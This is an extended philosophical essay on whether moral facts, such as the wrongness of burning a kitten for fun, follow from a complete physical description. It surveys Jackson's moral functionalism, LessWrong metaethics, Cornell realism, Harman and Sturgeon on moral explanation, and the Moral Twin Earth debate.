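Suppose that worlds could differ only in whether the kitten can feel pain and whether the man burns it for fun or for money, which makes four possible worlds. If W is true in the two where the kitten can feel pain, then D is "the kitten can feel pain and he burns it for fun, or the kitten can feel pain and he burns it for money". Jackson applies the same method to the predicate "is wrong" by listing every possible wrong act and describing each one fully. He concludes that wrongness is a descriptive property.

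The real list would be enormous because, as Brandom points out, there are uncountably many possible worlds if particles can be anywhere in a continuous space. No ordinary language could contain D, and it is unclear what one that did would be like. Jackson accepts that D may need an infinitely long sentence. This seems fair, because the argument is about which worlds make D true, not about whether anyone could say it.

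Brandom is also unsure which words count as descriptive. For example, if the law allowed an employer to describe a candidate but not to evaluate him, it is unclear whether she could call him honest. Jackson treats "honest" as borderline and counts any doubtful word as non-descriptive. This causes no problem in the kitten case, because P and Q contain no words as doubtful as "honest".

Williamson (2001) raises a technical objection in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*. Jackson assumes that worlds with the same descriptive nature have the same moral nature. This is enough for the argument about the sentence W, but the predicate "is wrong" needs the stronger assumption that no two *acts* could be alike descriptively and differ morally. Imagine a world with two exactly similar burnings in mirror-image galaxies, of which only one is wrong. If every world with the same descriptive nature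 also contains one wrong burning and one innocent one, Jackson's assumption holds, but no descriptive predicate picks out the wrong burning. Most people would find that world absurd, so they can accept the stronger assumption.

The more serious dispute is about the last step, which infers that "wrong" and a descriptive predicate stand for one property because they apply to exactly the same possible acts. Suikkanen's *Non-Naturalism* reports that non-naturalists reply with pairs such as being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle. Every possible triangle that has one property has the other, but having equal sides seems different from having equal angles. Jackson thinks each pair is one property with two names, and that otherwise there would be absurdly many properties. Majors's *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties* (2005) objects that supervenience doesn't show moral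 properties to be descriptive. Even if the descriptive predicate applies to all and only the wrong acts, the property it picks out might still be a moral one.

Suikkanen suggests using Leibniz's law to settle whether wrongness is a descriptive property. Under this law, if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. It can be applied to properties because they have properties too, as redness has the property of being a colour. A non-naturalist may say that wrongness gives everyone a reason not to act and that the property of fitting one of infinitely many descriptions does not, so they are different properties. A naturalist can deny this difference by holding that a property is nothing more than a pattern of which things have it in which possible worlds. But someone who already believes in non-natural properties has no reason to accept that view, and Suikkanen concludes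 that Jackson's argument alone gives them no new reason to change their mind.

The argument also doesn't help the reader of P to work out W. The list begins with the worlds where W is true, so whoever compiles it has to decide whether the man did wrong before she can tell whether the kitten's world belongs on it. If supervenience is knowable a priori, as Jackson thinks, she knows that some descriptive sentence matches W perfectly, but not which one. Bart Streumer, an error theorist, accepts this part of Jackson's case. *Necessarily Coextensive Predicates and Reduction* separates it from the second part, which is meant to identify the descriptive properties that the moral ones are. Streumer rejects that part.

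### "Wrong" as a place in a theory

The second part of Jackson's case is a method for defining moral terms. Lewis treats pain as whatever plays a certain role, and Jackson likewise treats wrongness as whatever plays a certain role in people's moral beliefs. Jackson and Pettit (2023) set out the latest version in *Moral Functionalism*. They call people's shared moral beliefs "folk morality" and divide them into three kinds of clause. Input clauses connect descriptive facts to moral verdicts, as in "inflicting suffering is bad". Internal clauses connect moral verdicts to one another, as in "what is best is always permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs to behaviour. For example, people who come to believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

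Suppose for simplicity that folk morality contained only three platitudes, one of each kind:

- Causing pain for fun is wrong.
- Every act is either wrong or permissible, and no act is both.
- People who believe that an act is wrong tend to avoid it.

Replace "wrong" with *x* and "permissible" with *y*, and state that there are properties that fit. The result is what philosophers call a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who devised the method in the 1920s for the theoretical words of science:

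- There are properties *x* and *y* such that every act of causing pain for fun has *x*, every act has exactly one of *x* and *y*, and people who believe that an act has *x* tend to avoid it.

If T(*x*, *y*) is short for the three conditions, the definition is:

- An act *a* is wrong if and only if ∃*x* ∃*y* [*a* has *x*, and T(*x*, *y*)].

The right-hand side contains no moral word, and it isn't circular or empty. The reader can use the definition to derive W. She knows from P and Q that the burning caused pain and that the man did it for fun. She also knows that at least one pair of properties fits, because the property of causing pain for fun fits *x* and its absence fits *y*, as long as people tend to avoid acts that they believe cause pain for fun. Anyone who doubts that physics settles psychology can add this psychological fact to the premises. Any property that fits *x* belongs to every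 act of causing pain for fun, so it belongs to the burning, and the burning is therefore wrong.

As evidence that moral words work like this, Jackson and Pettit point to the way philosophers argue. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it would sometimes permit punishing an innocent person, that it demands too much, and that nobody could be moved by it. These complaints concern input, internal and output clauses respectively. If utilitarians answered all of them to everyone's satisfaction, Jackson and Pettit say, it would be "game over". An opponent can reply that everyone might be satisfied and still be mistaken, as Carroll said about universal agreement on what is good. But it's hard to say what further evidence a moral theory could have, and philosophers test definitions of "knowledge" in a similar way.

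### Which platitudes, and whose

The toy definition has a flaw that Williamson noticed in the real one. The property of causing pain also fits *x*, since every act of causing pain for fun has it and people tend to avoid acts that they believe cause pain. So by this definition, a dentist who drills a tooth does wrong. We could require that exactly one pair of properties fits, but since more than one does, nothing would then count as wrong, not even burning the kitten. Williamson's general point is that if folk morality is loose enough that some set of properties is sure to fit it, several sets may fit it.

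Adding platitudes, such as one about dentists, would help. W is safer than most moral claims anyway, because every property that fits *x* belongs to the burning. But W is safe only because "causing pain for fun is wrong" is one of the platitudes. This is the same bridge principle that Harris and others needed, and Jackson can use it only if it is part of the meaning of "wrong".

Michael Smith described a related difficulty, the permutation problem, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he asked how to analyse ordinary moral concepts and whether anything falls under them. He used colour as an example. People know that red things look red to normal observers in good light, and that red is more like orange than like yellow. If we replace every colour word with a variable, we are left with "things with *x* look to have *x* to normal observers in good light, and *x* is more like *y* than like *z*".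 Other colours fit this description as well as red does, because removing the colour words also removed the information that distinguished them.

The same could happen with moral words. If the second platitude in the toy theory were the only one, we could swap "wrong" and "permissible" without changing anything, so burning a kitten would fit the place of either. The input and output clauses prevent the swap. But Smith doubted that the platitudes contain enough descriptive information once all the moral words are removed, because so many of them connect one moral word to another. He preferred an analysis that keeps some normative language, on which right acts are roughly those we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. P does not contain the word "rational", so that analysis helps the reader of P less than Jackson's does.

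Input clauses could solve the permutation problem, but they are also what people disagree about. Hatzimoysis argues that if mature folk morality includes only what all moral systems share, it will consist of trivia such as "the just person does the morally right thing", which has almost no descriptive content. If it includes more, he argues, people whose morality differs will be misusing the word "right" and not merely mistaken. His example is someone who thinks that rightness is protecting your friends and harming your enemies, a view that seems false but meaningful.

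The Parisians who gathered at midsummer to watch cats burn apparently saw nothing wrong with it. They are a harder case for the view that "burning cats for fun is wrong" is part of what "wrong" means. If that view is right, they either misunderstood their own word for "wrong" or meant something different by it than we do. It seems more natural to say that they understood the word and were wrong about burning cats. Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment about a planet with a rival moral theory, raises the same problem.

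Jackson answers that the definition should use *mature* folk morality, the theory people would reach after removing inconsistencies and thinking everything through. The Parisians' views about cats would not survive this process, though the rest of their morality might have been close enough to ours for them to share our word "wrong". Jackson and Pettit also allow that a property can be wrongness if it fits the role nearly enough. Similarly, people had thought atoms were unsplittable by definition, but when physicists split the atom, nobody concluded that there were no atoms.

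Whether people would converge is an open question, and Jackson said in 1998 that he was assuming they would, as he hoped and believed. He and Pettit now argue that moral philosophers must think they can convince people, or they wouldn't write so many books. That is weak evidence, since people also write about things on which they expect to be ignored. If people wouldn't converge, Jackson and Pettit say, there may be several mature moralities with overlapping meanings for "wrong", and some moral disagreements would be merely verbal. They add that every theory of moral language faces this risk, because whether two people mean the same thing by a word is always an empirical question. Robinson's *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* starts from Jackson's version to defend what Robinson calls ethical quasi-relativism. This may matter little for W, as it's hard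 to imagine a mature morality in which it is fine to burn a kitten for fun.

Hatzimoysis also asks what makes reflection "critical" or a debate "fair". If these words are normative, so is part of the definition, and the reader of P cannot work out from the particles alone which debates count. Jackson can reply that the reflection only helps us find the right theory, and that the definition contains the theory, not the debate that led to it. But the reader must still work out which theory is mature. She can use her own understanding of "wrong" to do this, if that understanding is enough to settle the matter. Jackson's case then depends on how much someone has to know to understand the word.

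### Fixed functions and stipulated meanings

Two writers on the website LessWrong have defended related views outside academic philosophy. Yudkowsky (2012), in *By Which It May Be Judged*, holds that "right" names a particular logical function, roughly a very complicated calculation that takes a situation and returns a verdict. In his simple example, three people find a pie at the same moment. Yancy thinks each should have a third, while Zaire wants all of it. Fairness here is the procedure of dividing equally, which gives each person a third. Zaire's opinion doesn't change that result, just as nobody's opinion changes the result of a sum.

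Yudkowsky agrees that P contains no wrongness, and argues that we shouldn't expect it to. If a table holds one heap of two apples and another of three, the product of the two numbers is six, but no one would find a six by grinding up the table. Likewise, no one would find an atom of justice by grinding up the universe. He adds that if rightness were written on a physical object, such as a stone tablet, someone could make it good to kill babies by rewriting the tablet. Since we can't make sense of that, he concludes that rightness must be something logical. On this view, P and Q are the input, and W is the function's verdict.

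He also explains why Moore's question would feel open even if the function were written out in full. When people judge that something is right, they think about life, happiness, fairness and so on. They can't see the calculation in their own brains, so it would look unfamiliar written out. This explains the feeling better than Jackson's sum does, because someone who checks a sum can see that it is correct.

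The function is supposed to be fixed. If someone rewired Yudkowsky's brain so that he felt the thrill of mathematical elegance on seeing proofs with a lot of vowels, those proofs would not become elegant, and his feeling would be about vowels instead. In the same way, if a drug made everyone enjoy burning kittens, W would stay true. Yudkowsky also imagines an agent called Clippy that cares only about making more paperclips. Clippy is not mistaken about what is right, because it never considers that question and calculates something else instead.

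A critic will ask why our function is better than Clippy's. Yudkowsky answers that "better" also names one of our functions, and that by this function life is better than paperclips. This is consistent, but it means that no neutral argument for W could persuade someone whose function differs. Non-naturalists want more than that, though many naturalists do not. Yudkowsky admits that people who seem to disagree about morality may just be using one word for different functions. One reader of the post doubted that human intuitions are similar enough for us all to share one function, which is the problem of convergence again.

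Muehlhauser (2011), in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, allows that moral words can mean different things to different speakers. He compares them to "sound" in the question of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, and it doesn't if "sound" means an experience. Once people say which they mean, they have nothing left to argue about. Likewise, if Harris uses "better" to mean "tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures", we can look for evidence about what does that. If a theologian uses "ought" for what a just and loving God approves of, Muehlhauser answers that there is no such God, so the word refers to nothing. On this view, when someone defines "ought" in natural terms, her definition connects "is" to "ought", and Moore's question is out of place.

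By this method the reader can derive W as soon as she chooses a suitable meaning, but the man with the matches can choose another. Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, objected in a separate online exchange with Muehlhauser that what people say they mean may not be what they mean. Believing that murder is wrong because Yahweh forbids it is not the same as meaning "Yahweh forbids murder" by "murder is wrong". Muehlhauser did not share this intuition, but he accepted that working from stipulated meanings, which he calls "austere" metaethics, is only part of the job. The other part, "empathic" metaethics, would study the thinking that leads people to ask moral questions when they can't define their terms. That is much closer to what Jackson and Yudkowsky were trying to do, and in his post Muehlhauser leaves it for later.

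Will Sawin replied to Muehlhauser in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* (2011) with an example about water. An artificial intelligence is trying to learn what Bob means by "water". Bob sometimes muddles his words or hallucinates, so it gives him all the time, intelligence and other help he wants, and then lets him decide. Something is water, in Bob's language, if and only if Bob would then decide that it is. But this is not what "water" means, because "This is water" is a statement about the stuff in the glass, not about Bob's mind. Also, if Bob used this definition as his test, he would have to ask what he would decide, and the Bob who was deciding would have to ask the same question, without end.

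Even if the man did wrong exactly when we would condemn him after perfect reflection, "he did wrong" does not mean "we would condemn him after perfect reflection". Wei Dai gave a mathematical parallel. A good enough method would find the trillionth digit of pi, but "the trillionth digit of pi" does not mean "whatever this method produces". This objection works against definitions that mention the process of reflection, but it doesn't refute Jackson or Yudkowsky, who can say that reflection only reveals a meaning that was already there.

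Sawin has another objection that does apply to them. If "should" has a definition in physical terms, it must be extremely long, because it has to include everything that people value. Sawin finds it suspicious that such a simple word should need such a long definition, and thinks it is long because it lists what we believe is important. Suppose one person thinks that the pain of animals matters and another doesn't. If the definition settles the question, one of them has misunderstood a word. But they seem to disagree about whether the pain matters, not about what a word means. Jackson can reply that people who share a meaning often disagree about what follows from it, as they do over hard cases of knowledge. That reply is more convincing for knowledge, where most people give the same verdict on the story of Smith and the Ford, than for questions on which whole societies have differed.

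### A formal argument from ordinary speech

Tisthammer's argument turns the appeal to meaning against naturalism. He calls the ordinary way of talking "folk moral semantics", and takes it to be part of the meaning of the moral "ought" that it does not have only descriptive characteristics. The proof takes 24 lines of predicate logic, but Tisthammer also gives a simplified version:

1. The vocabulary of psychology and the natural sciences can express every natural fact in full.
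2. Purely descriptive language can express whatever that vocabulary can.
3. If purely descriptive language can express a fact in full, the fact is descriptive.
4. If folk moral semantics applies to facts about duty, none of them is a descriptive fact.
5. So if folk moral semantics applies to facts about duty, none of them is a natural fact.

The argument is valid, and lines 1, 3 and 4 are true by Tisthammer's definitions. He defends line 2 by arguing that physics, chemistry and biology describe how things are, and he stipulates that psychology deals only with descriptive facts. Lines 1 to 3 also imply that all natural facts are descriptive, so anyone who thinks moral facts are natural should agree with Jackson that they are descriptive.

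Some naturalists would reject this. Nicholas Sturgeon calls it highly questionable that moral facts, if natural, could be fully stated in non-moral terms. He could deny line 2 by saying that a complete psychology would need words like "cruel" or "unjust", or reject Tisthammer's definition of "natural". Tisthammer replies that a naturalism whose moral facts fall outside the subject matter of the sciences is a form of non-naturalism. Pekka Väyrynen objects that there may be more natural properties than any language has words for, just as there were too many worlds for Jackson's list. Tisthammer answers that the type of language is what matters, just as ten digits and a decimal point are enough in principle to write any real number, even though nobody could finish writing most of them.

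An analytic naturalist such as Jackson can accept all four premises and deny that folk moral semantics is correct. On his view, "ought" has a purely descriptive meaning, which ordinary speakers use without being able to state it. Tisthammer's conclusion is conditional, and he accepts that someone who uses "ought" in another sense can be a naturalist about morality in that sense. His evidence for the condition is that people treat "is" and "ought" as different, and "you should not set cats on fire" as more than a description. Non-naturalists and expressivists can welcome this evidence. But words that people treat as different may still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. Tisthammer allows that some descriptive quality might belong to all and only the obligatory acts in every possible world. A synthetic naturalist can say that obligation is this quality, whatever ordinary speakers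 take the word to imply.

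## Whether wrongness is a natural property found by inquiry

Two expressions can stand for the same thing even when people who understand both can sensibly doubt that they do. "Hesperus" was a name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" a name for the morning star, and both turned out to be the planet Venus. Moore assumed that if "good" and some natural expression stood for the same property, anyone who understood both could see that they did. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, use the Hesperus example to explain why most philosophers now think Moore's argument fails.

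Synthetic naturalists say the same about wrongness, usually with water as their example:

1. Wrongness is some natural property N, just as water is H2O.
2. So in every possible world, whatever has N is wrong.
3. P settles that the burning has N.
4. So W is true in every possible world where P is true.

The step from line 1 to line 2 relies on Saul Kripke's idea that "water" stands for the same stuff when we talk about other possible worlds as it does here. So if a world's lakes hold some other clear liquid, they contain no water, rather than water with a different chemistry. If "wrong" works the same way, P necessitates W, even though no one could discover line 1 by thinking about the word. The synthetic naturalist still has to explain how people came to talk about N without a definition of it, and to give evidence that N exists.

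### Boyd on how "good" refers

Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink developed the best-known version of this view in the 1980s. It is called Cornell realism, after the university where its main advocates studied or worked. Cornell realists hold that moral properties are natural properties, like those that scientists study, but that we may be unable to define them in non-moral words.

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, starts with how scientific words come to refer to things. Even before chemistry, people who said "water" were talking about H2O, because that was what they were drinking and pointing at. Boyd's rough rule is that a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include ways of recognising easy cases, the handing down of true beliefs and deference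 to experts. Boyd says the property "regulates" the use of the term when these mechanisms are in place. People can still make large mistakes. Newton's followers were talking about mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time.

Boyd suggests that the use of "good" is regulated by a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as love, friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and play. In moderation these goods support one another, and mutual respect and political democracy help keep them together. He compares the cluster to a biological species. Members of a species resemble one another, and interbreeding keeps them alike, but no list of features fits all and only the members. On this view, an action is good to the extent that it promotes the goods in the cluster or whatever holds them together.

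On this view, people have to learn what is good from experience, including social experiments. Boyd thinks nobody could have understood what democracy contributes to human life before the first limited democracies existed, and that people could see how morally peculiar slavery was only after that.

He considers the objection that talk of rights in the sixteenth century served the interests of kings and nobles, as in the doctrine of the divine right of kings. He replies that the doctrine was useful to kings only because people also used the language of rights in connection with their own real needs. Otherwise an appeal to a king's rights would have impressed nobody.

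The kitten is hard for Boyd to account for because every good in his cluster is a human good, and secretly burning a stray does little damage to any of them. Foot's account of natural goodness has the same problem. Boyd offers the cluster only as a worked example, so he could add the needs of animals. But he can't add them just because kittens matter, since the cluster has to be what actually regulates people's use of "good". He would have to show that animal pain has influenced what people call good and bad, which is plausible for most people today but less so for the Parisians who burned cats at midsummer.

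Boyd accepts that a person could recognise a moral fact and have no reason to act on it. But he thinks most of us notice how others are doing through sympathy, which also moves us to care about them, so someone who lacks sympathy will tend to be worse at seeing harm. The man with the matches may be an exception, like the con artists who Boyd says may understand other people's feelings through theory alone.

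### Railton on interests

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, is more specific about what N is. He begins with what is good for a single person. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk, but he doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete information and flawless reasoning, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were back in Lonnie's position. He would want himself to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make this true, and Lonnie-Plus merely knows those facts.

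Railton then equates moral rightness with what is rational from a social point of view, meaning what we would rationally approve of if we had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. If "everyone" includes the kitten, the burning falls far short of this standard, since the man gains a moment's amusement and the kitten loses everything. A Kitten-Plus that knows all the facts is odd to imagine, but the facts about the kitten's body and nerves can determine its interests without one. But because Railton adds up interests, a large enough crowd of amused spectators raises the same problem for him as for Rawlette.

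Railton doesn't claim that "right" means any of this. He thinks we have reason to accept the property because it explains things. An "ought" can be part of an explanation, as when we say that a roof collapsed under the snow because the rafters ought to have been thicker. Similarly, a society that ignores the interests of some group has a potential for unrest, even if all its members believe that it is just. Unrest puts pressure on the society to take more account of the group. Railton's examples include rebellions against the feudal estates and the campaigns for voting rights and collective bargaining. He admits that other forces often outweigh this pressure, and that plantation slavery in the New World began late in history and lasted hundreds of years.

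Railton says that groups unable to mobilise, such as children and future generations, depend on other people to adopt their interests. Kittens can't mobilise either, so even if burning them is wrong by his standard, its wrongness explains little about social unrest. Critics also doubt that rightness explains anything in the human cases. Perhaps the ignored interests explain the unrest, and it adds nothing to say that ignoring them was wrong.

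### Harman's burning cat

Gilbert Harman had raised this kind of doubt in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). In his example, someone sees hoodlums set fire to a cat and immediately judges that it is wrong. He compared her with a physicist who sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and judges that a proton has gone by. As Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) explains the comparison, the argument is roughly this:

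1. An observation gives us reason to believe in facts of some kind only if such facts help to explain why the observer made it.
2. The best explanation of the physicist's judgement includes a proton.
3. The best explanation of the onlooker's judgement is that she saw the fire and believes that cruelty to animals is wrong.
4. That explanation is complete whether or not burning the cat really is wrong.
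5. So her judgement gives us no reason to believe in moral facts.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) by asking what would have happened if the supposed explanation had been missing. Without the proton there would have been no trail, and the physicist would not have made her judgement. By the same test, if Harman is right that the wrongness is irrelevant to the onlooker's judgement, she would have judged the act wrong even if it had not been. Sturgeon denies this. The act was wrong because it was gratuitously cruel, so if it had not been wrong, it would not have been gratuitously cruel. The hoodlums might have been stroking the cat, and the onlooker would not have thought that wrong.

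Whether Sturgeon is right depends on what we keep the same when we imagine that the act was not wrong. Harman keeps the cat, the fire and the hoodlums' amusement, and removes only the wrongness. But if the act was wrong and supervenience is true, no such world is possible. Someone who reasoned this way about water would say that if there had been no water in the glass, she would still have believed there was, because the H2O molecules would still have been there. She would be mistaken, since without water there would have been no H2O molecules. Harman's version therefore assumes either that wrongness can differ while the natural facts stay the same, or that the act was never wrong.

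To imagine the act not being wrong, Sturgeon keeps the link between wrongness and cruelty and changes what the hoodlums do. He therefore assumes a bridge principle, that gratuitous cruelty is wrong, which someone who doubts moral facts will not grant. He thinks this is fair because the physicist also relies on a theory when she takes a trail as a sign of a proton, and a false theory would mislead her too.

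Still, Sturgeon's test is too easy to pass. Suppose someone believes in an invisible god who is offended by all and only gratuitously cruel acts. If we keep that connection fixed, the hoodlums would not have been cruel if the god had not been offended, and the believer would not have judged that the god was offended. So the god passes the test, but this is no evidence that the god exists.

Oliveira and Perrine report in *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties* that Harman pressed a related objection in 1986, asking why the judgement depends on the moral fact. Sturgeon answered that moral facts get their causal powers from the natural facts on which they supervene. A runner's pain makes her stop, even though the pain depends on what her nerves are doing, and he thinks wrongness can cause things in the same way. This separates wrongness from the offended god, who is not supposed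 to consist of natural facts. But the answer will convince only people who already think that wrongness consists of natural facts.

Sturgeon also used moral facts to explain what people do. Midshipman Woodworth led a rescue party for the Donner Party, migrants trapped in the Sierra Nevada, and Sturgeon explains his conduct by saying that he was "no damned good". Harman can reply that Woodworth was vain, indecisive and indifferent to the people he had to help, and that these traits are enough to explain his conduct. Sturgeon answers that Woodworth's being no damned good consisted in these traits. He also asks why widespread opposition to slavery, an ancient institution, first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America. Part of his explanation is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier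 forms in Latin America.

Cornell realists add that we would lose predictive power if we replaced moral explanations with lists of underlying facts. Pain depends on different physical states in different bodies, but the concept of pain lets us predict that an injured runner will stop even if we know nothing about her nerves. Likewise, knowing that someone is depraved helps us predict what he will do in situations unlike any he has faced.

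Oliveira and Perrine do not think this shows that moral properties are natural. They call a property natural if the correct scientific account of the world requires it, and argue that scientific explanations are a guide to what exists in a way that moral explanations are not. For example, we might explain why a party ended early by saying that the guests were dull, without expecting dullness to appear in a finished science. They add that typical natural properties have features that moral properties lack, which is some reason to think moral properties are not natural.

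This matters less to the kitten argument than it may seem, because Claim 3 is only that P fixes every fact. P presumably fixes whether the guests were dull, whether or not dullness is useful to any science. A Cornell realist could stop calling wrongness "natural" and still hold that it is nothing beyond what P describes. But she would need a new argument for this, since the main evidence was that wrongness explains things the way scientific properties do.

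### Testing the comparison with water

The comparison with water is meant to show how P could necessitate W without anyone being able to work out W from P. But if Chalmers and Jackson are right, water is not an example of this, since a reader of P can work out that the glass contains water. Suppose we try to derive W in the same way, using Boyd's theory of reference:

| Where the step comes from | Water | Wrongness |
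|---|---|---|
| Understanding the word | Water is whatever fills the lakes and falls as rain around here | Wrongness is whatever property regulates our use of "wrong" |
| P | H2O does this | N regulates that use |
| P | There is H2O in the glass | The burning has N |
| Conclusion | There is water in the glass | The burning is wrong |

The first step in the column for wrongness is the weak one. Suppose the reader learns from P that what has always regulated our use of "wrong" is whether an act threatens the comfort of the rich. She would more likely conclude that people have been badly mistaken about what is wrong than that burning a stray kitten is fine because no rich person minds. But when she learns that the lakes are full of H2O, she does not conclude that people have been mistaken about what water is like and that real water is somewhere else.

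*Good on Twin Earth* (2014) offers the explanation that people defer to scientists about the true nature of water but not about what is good or right. They revise their moral views when their moral theory changes, and findings in psychology or social science matter only if that theory treats them as relevant. So understanding "wrong" doesn't seem to involve thinking that wrongness is whatever regulates our use of the word.

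Boyd can accept this. He doubts that any significant truths hold purely by the meaning of words, and he means his theory of reference to be a discovery too. Synthetic naturalists would then get the result they want, that W does not follow a priori, but they could no longer use water as their model. They might join Polger in denying that facts about water follow a priori from P. They might also argue that moral concepts are isolated from natural ones, as some physicalists say the concept of pain is isolated from concepts of nerves.

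Another option is what Jonathan Dancy calls one-term naturalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, one-term naturalists hold that goodness is a natural property to which only moral words refer. If someone asks which natural property goodness is, they answer, as Sturgeon does, that it is goodness. This answer is consistent, but it gives no second description of goodness, as "H2O" does for water, so nobody can discover what goodness is in the way that chemists discovered what water is.

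A synthetic naturalist must then explain how anyone learns W. Boyd argues that people start with roughly true moral beliefs and correct them against experience, and he compares moral intuitions to a physicist's trained hunches. A reader of P could reach W this way, but only because she already had some moral beliefs. That need not worry a naturalist who claims only that wrongness is nothing more than N, but Boyd's account gives no route to W for someone who starts with P alone.

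### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argued that moral words do not refer in the way "water" does. They adapted a story by Hilary Putnam about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Once visitors from Earth find this out, they conclude that "water" means something different there, so an Earthling who says "water is H2O" does not disagree with a Twin Earthling who says "water is XYZ".

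On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to praise, to blame and to decide what to do, but a different property regulates their use of these words. Suppose that on Earth the property is whether an act produces the most happiness, as in the example in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011). Suppose that on Moral Twin Earth it is whether an act obeys certain rules, including a rule against cruelty. Now suppose that someone burns a kitten in front of a stadium of spectators whose pleasure outweighs the kitten's pain. An Earthling says, "This isn't wrong," and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says, "Yes, it is."

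1. If Boyd's theory is correct, "wrong" stands for different properties in the two speakers' mouths.
2. In that case both speakers are telling the truth, and neither contradicts the other.
3. But they do disagree about whether the burning is wrong.
4. So Boyd's theory is not correct.

Line 3 rests on the intuition that the two would go on arguing about the kitten, whereas two people in the same position over the word "water" would note that they use it differently. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that a realist who treats moral words like scientific ones ends up as a relativist. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk the intuitions behind the story, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

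The story does not threaten W directly. When a man burns a kitten for amusement, the act fails to produce the most happiness and also breaks the rule against cruelty, so W is true in both languages. But there could also be a planet where the property that regulates "wrong" doesn't apply to burning kittens. On Boyd's theory, people there who said "Burning kittens isn't wrong" would be telling the truth and would not be denying W. Most people who believe W would want to say that these speakers are mistaken.

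*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defends the naturalist by appealing to Boyd's condition on reference. For a word to refer to a property, the property must cause people to use the word as they do, and using the word must give them knowledge of the property. Stipulating that different properties regulate the two languages therefore doesn't show that their words refer to different properties, because both communities might have imperfect knowledge of a single property. Horgan and Timmons could presumably add that each community knows a good deal about its own property and little about the other's.

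*Good on Twin Earth* proposes that moral words refer to the kinds that matter for moral theory, whether or not those kinds also matter for causal explanation. On this view, the two speakers can be talking about the same thing, and at least one of them can be mistaken. But to find out what "wrong" refers to, the reader of P would have to know which kinds are morally significant, and P does not contain that information in any obvious form.

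David Brink suggested that moral words refer to whatever natural properties people need in order to justify characters, actions and institutions to one another. The Earthling and the visitor are both trying to do this, so they can disagree about how. Brogaard and Slote object that this view commits Brink to anti-realism about truth, which fits badly with moral realism. They also argue that which properties best justify an action depends on who counts as a "person", and that cultures differ over which living beings have full moral status. If nobody owes a kitten a justification, then on Brink's account a man who burns one does nothing wrong as long as he can justify himself to every human being.

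Brogaard and Slote offer their own naturalism, which Slote had defended before. It holds that an act is wrong just when it shows that the agent lacks empathy. Lacking empathy is a natural property, but they think that reasoning alone tells us what counts as lacking it. On their view, a reader who knew from P and Q what the man did and why could work out W without further observation. Brogaard and Slote thus give up the synthetic naturalist's claim that inquiry is needed to find out what wrongness is, and their view raises Moore's question again. A millionaire who pays for a children's hospital only to lower his tax bill may show a striking lack of empathy, but it is far from obvious that paying for it was wrong.

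### Joints in nature and Williamson's realism

Another reply to Moral Twin Earth is that some properties are more natural than others, in a different sense of "natural". Being an electron marks a real division in the world, while being either an electron or a cow does not. If words tend to refer to the most natural property that roughly fits their use, and wrongness is such a property, then "wrong" could refer to it on both planets even though people there use the word differently. Mark van Roojen defended a reply of this kind in 2006. It would give the Earthling and the visitor something to disagree about, but the naturalist would have to show that one moral property is more natural than its rivals. That looks difficult at the level of particles, where failing to produce the most happiness and breaking a rule against cruelty look equally complicated.

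Even if one property stood out, it isn't clear why that should matter to someone deciding what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, borrows an example from Matti Eklund about two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. Suppose all the food one community likes contains a certain chemical element, so its word picks out a more joint-carving property. Nobody would infer that this community has better taste.

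Timothy Williamson thinks that realists can accept what Horgan and Timmons describe. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, Williamson (2021) argues that we should treat moral words, knowledge and properties like any others until someone shows that they need special treatment. Sharon Street had argued that if two communities use "good" for different properties and neither is mistaken, this is not genuine realism. Williamson answers that the word "water" works the same way. Earthlings and Twin Earthlings use it for different substances and neither group is mistaken, but no one infers that chemistry depends on our minds. What a community means by "good" depends on its members, as with any word, but whether something has that property need not depend on them.

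Such properties may be "parochial", meaning that they interest only some creatures. When a leopard chases an impala, the leopard in effect judges that a catch would be good and the impala judges that it would be bad. Williamson thinks that both are right, because each is tracking its own needs, which are real features of the world. In this sense the burning was bad for the kitten and, briefly, good for the man. But someone who asserts W seems to be saying something that the man would be mistaken to deny, rather than taking the kitten's side in a conflict of interests. Williamson allows that morality may aspire to this kind of universality. He compares the attempt to remove bias towards oneself, one's nation or one's species with the way physicists removed parochial elements from their picture of the world, and he leaves open how far moral thinkers can get.

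Williamson (2025) collects and expands his work on these questions in *Good as Usual*. Clarke-Doane grants that moral facts exist in this sense, but objects that someone who knew the moral facts of both planets would still have to decide which to act on.

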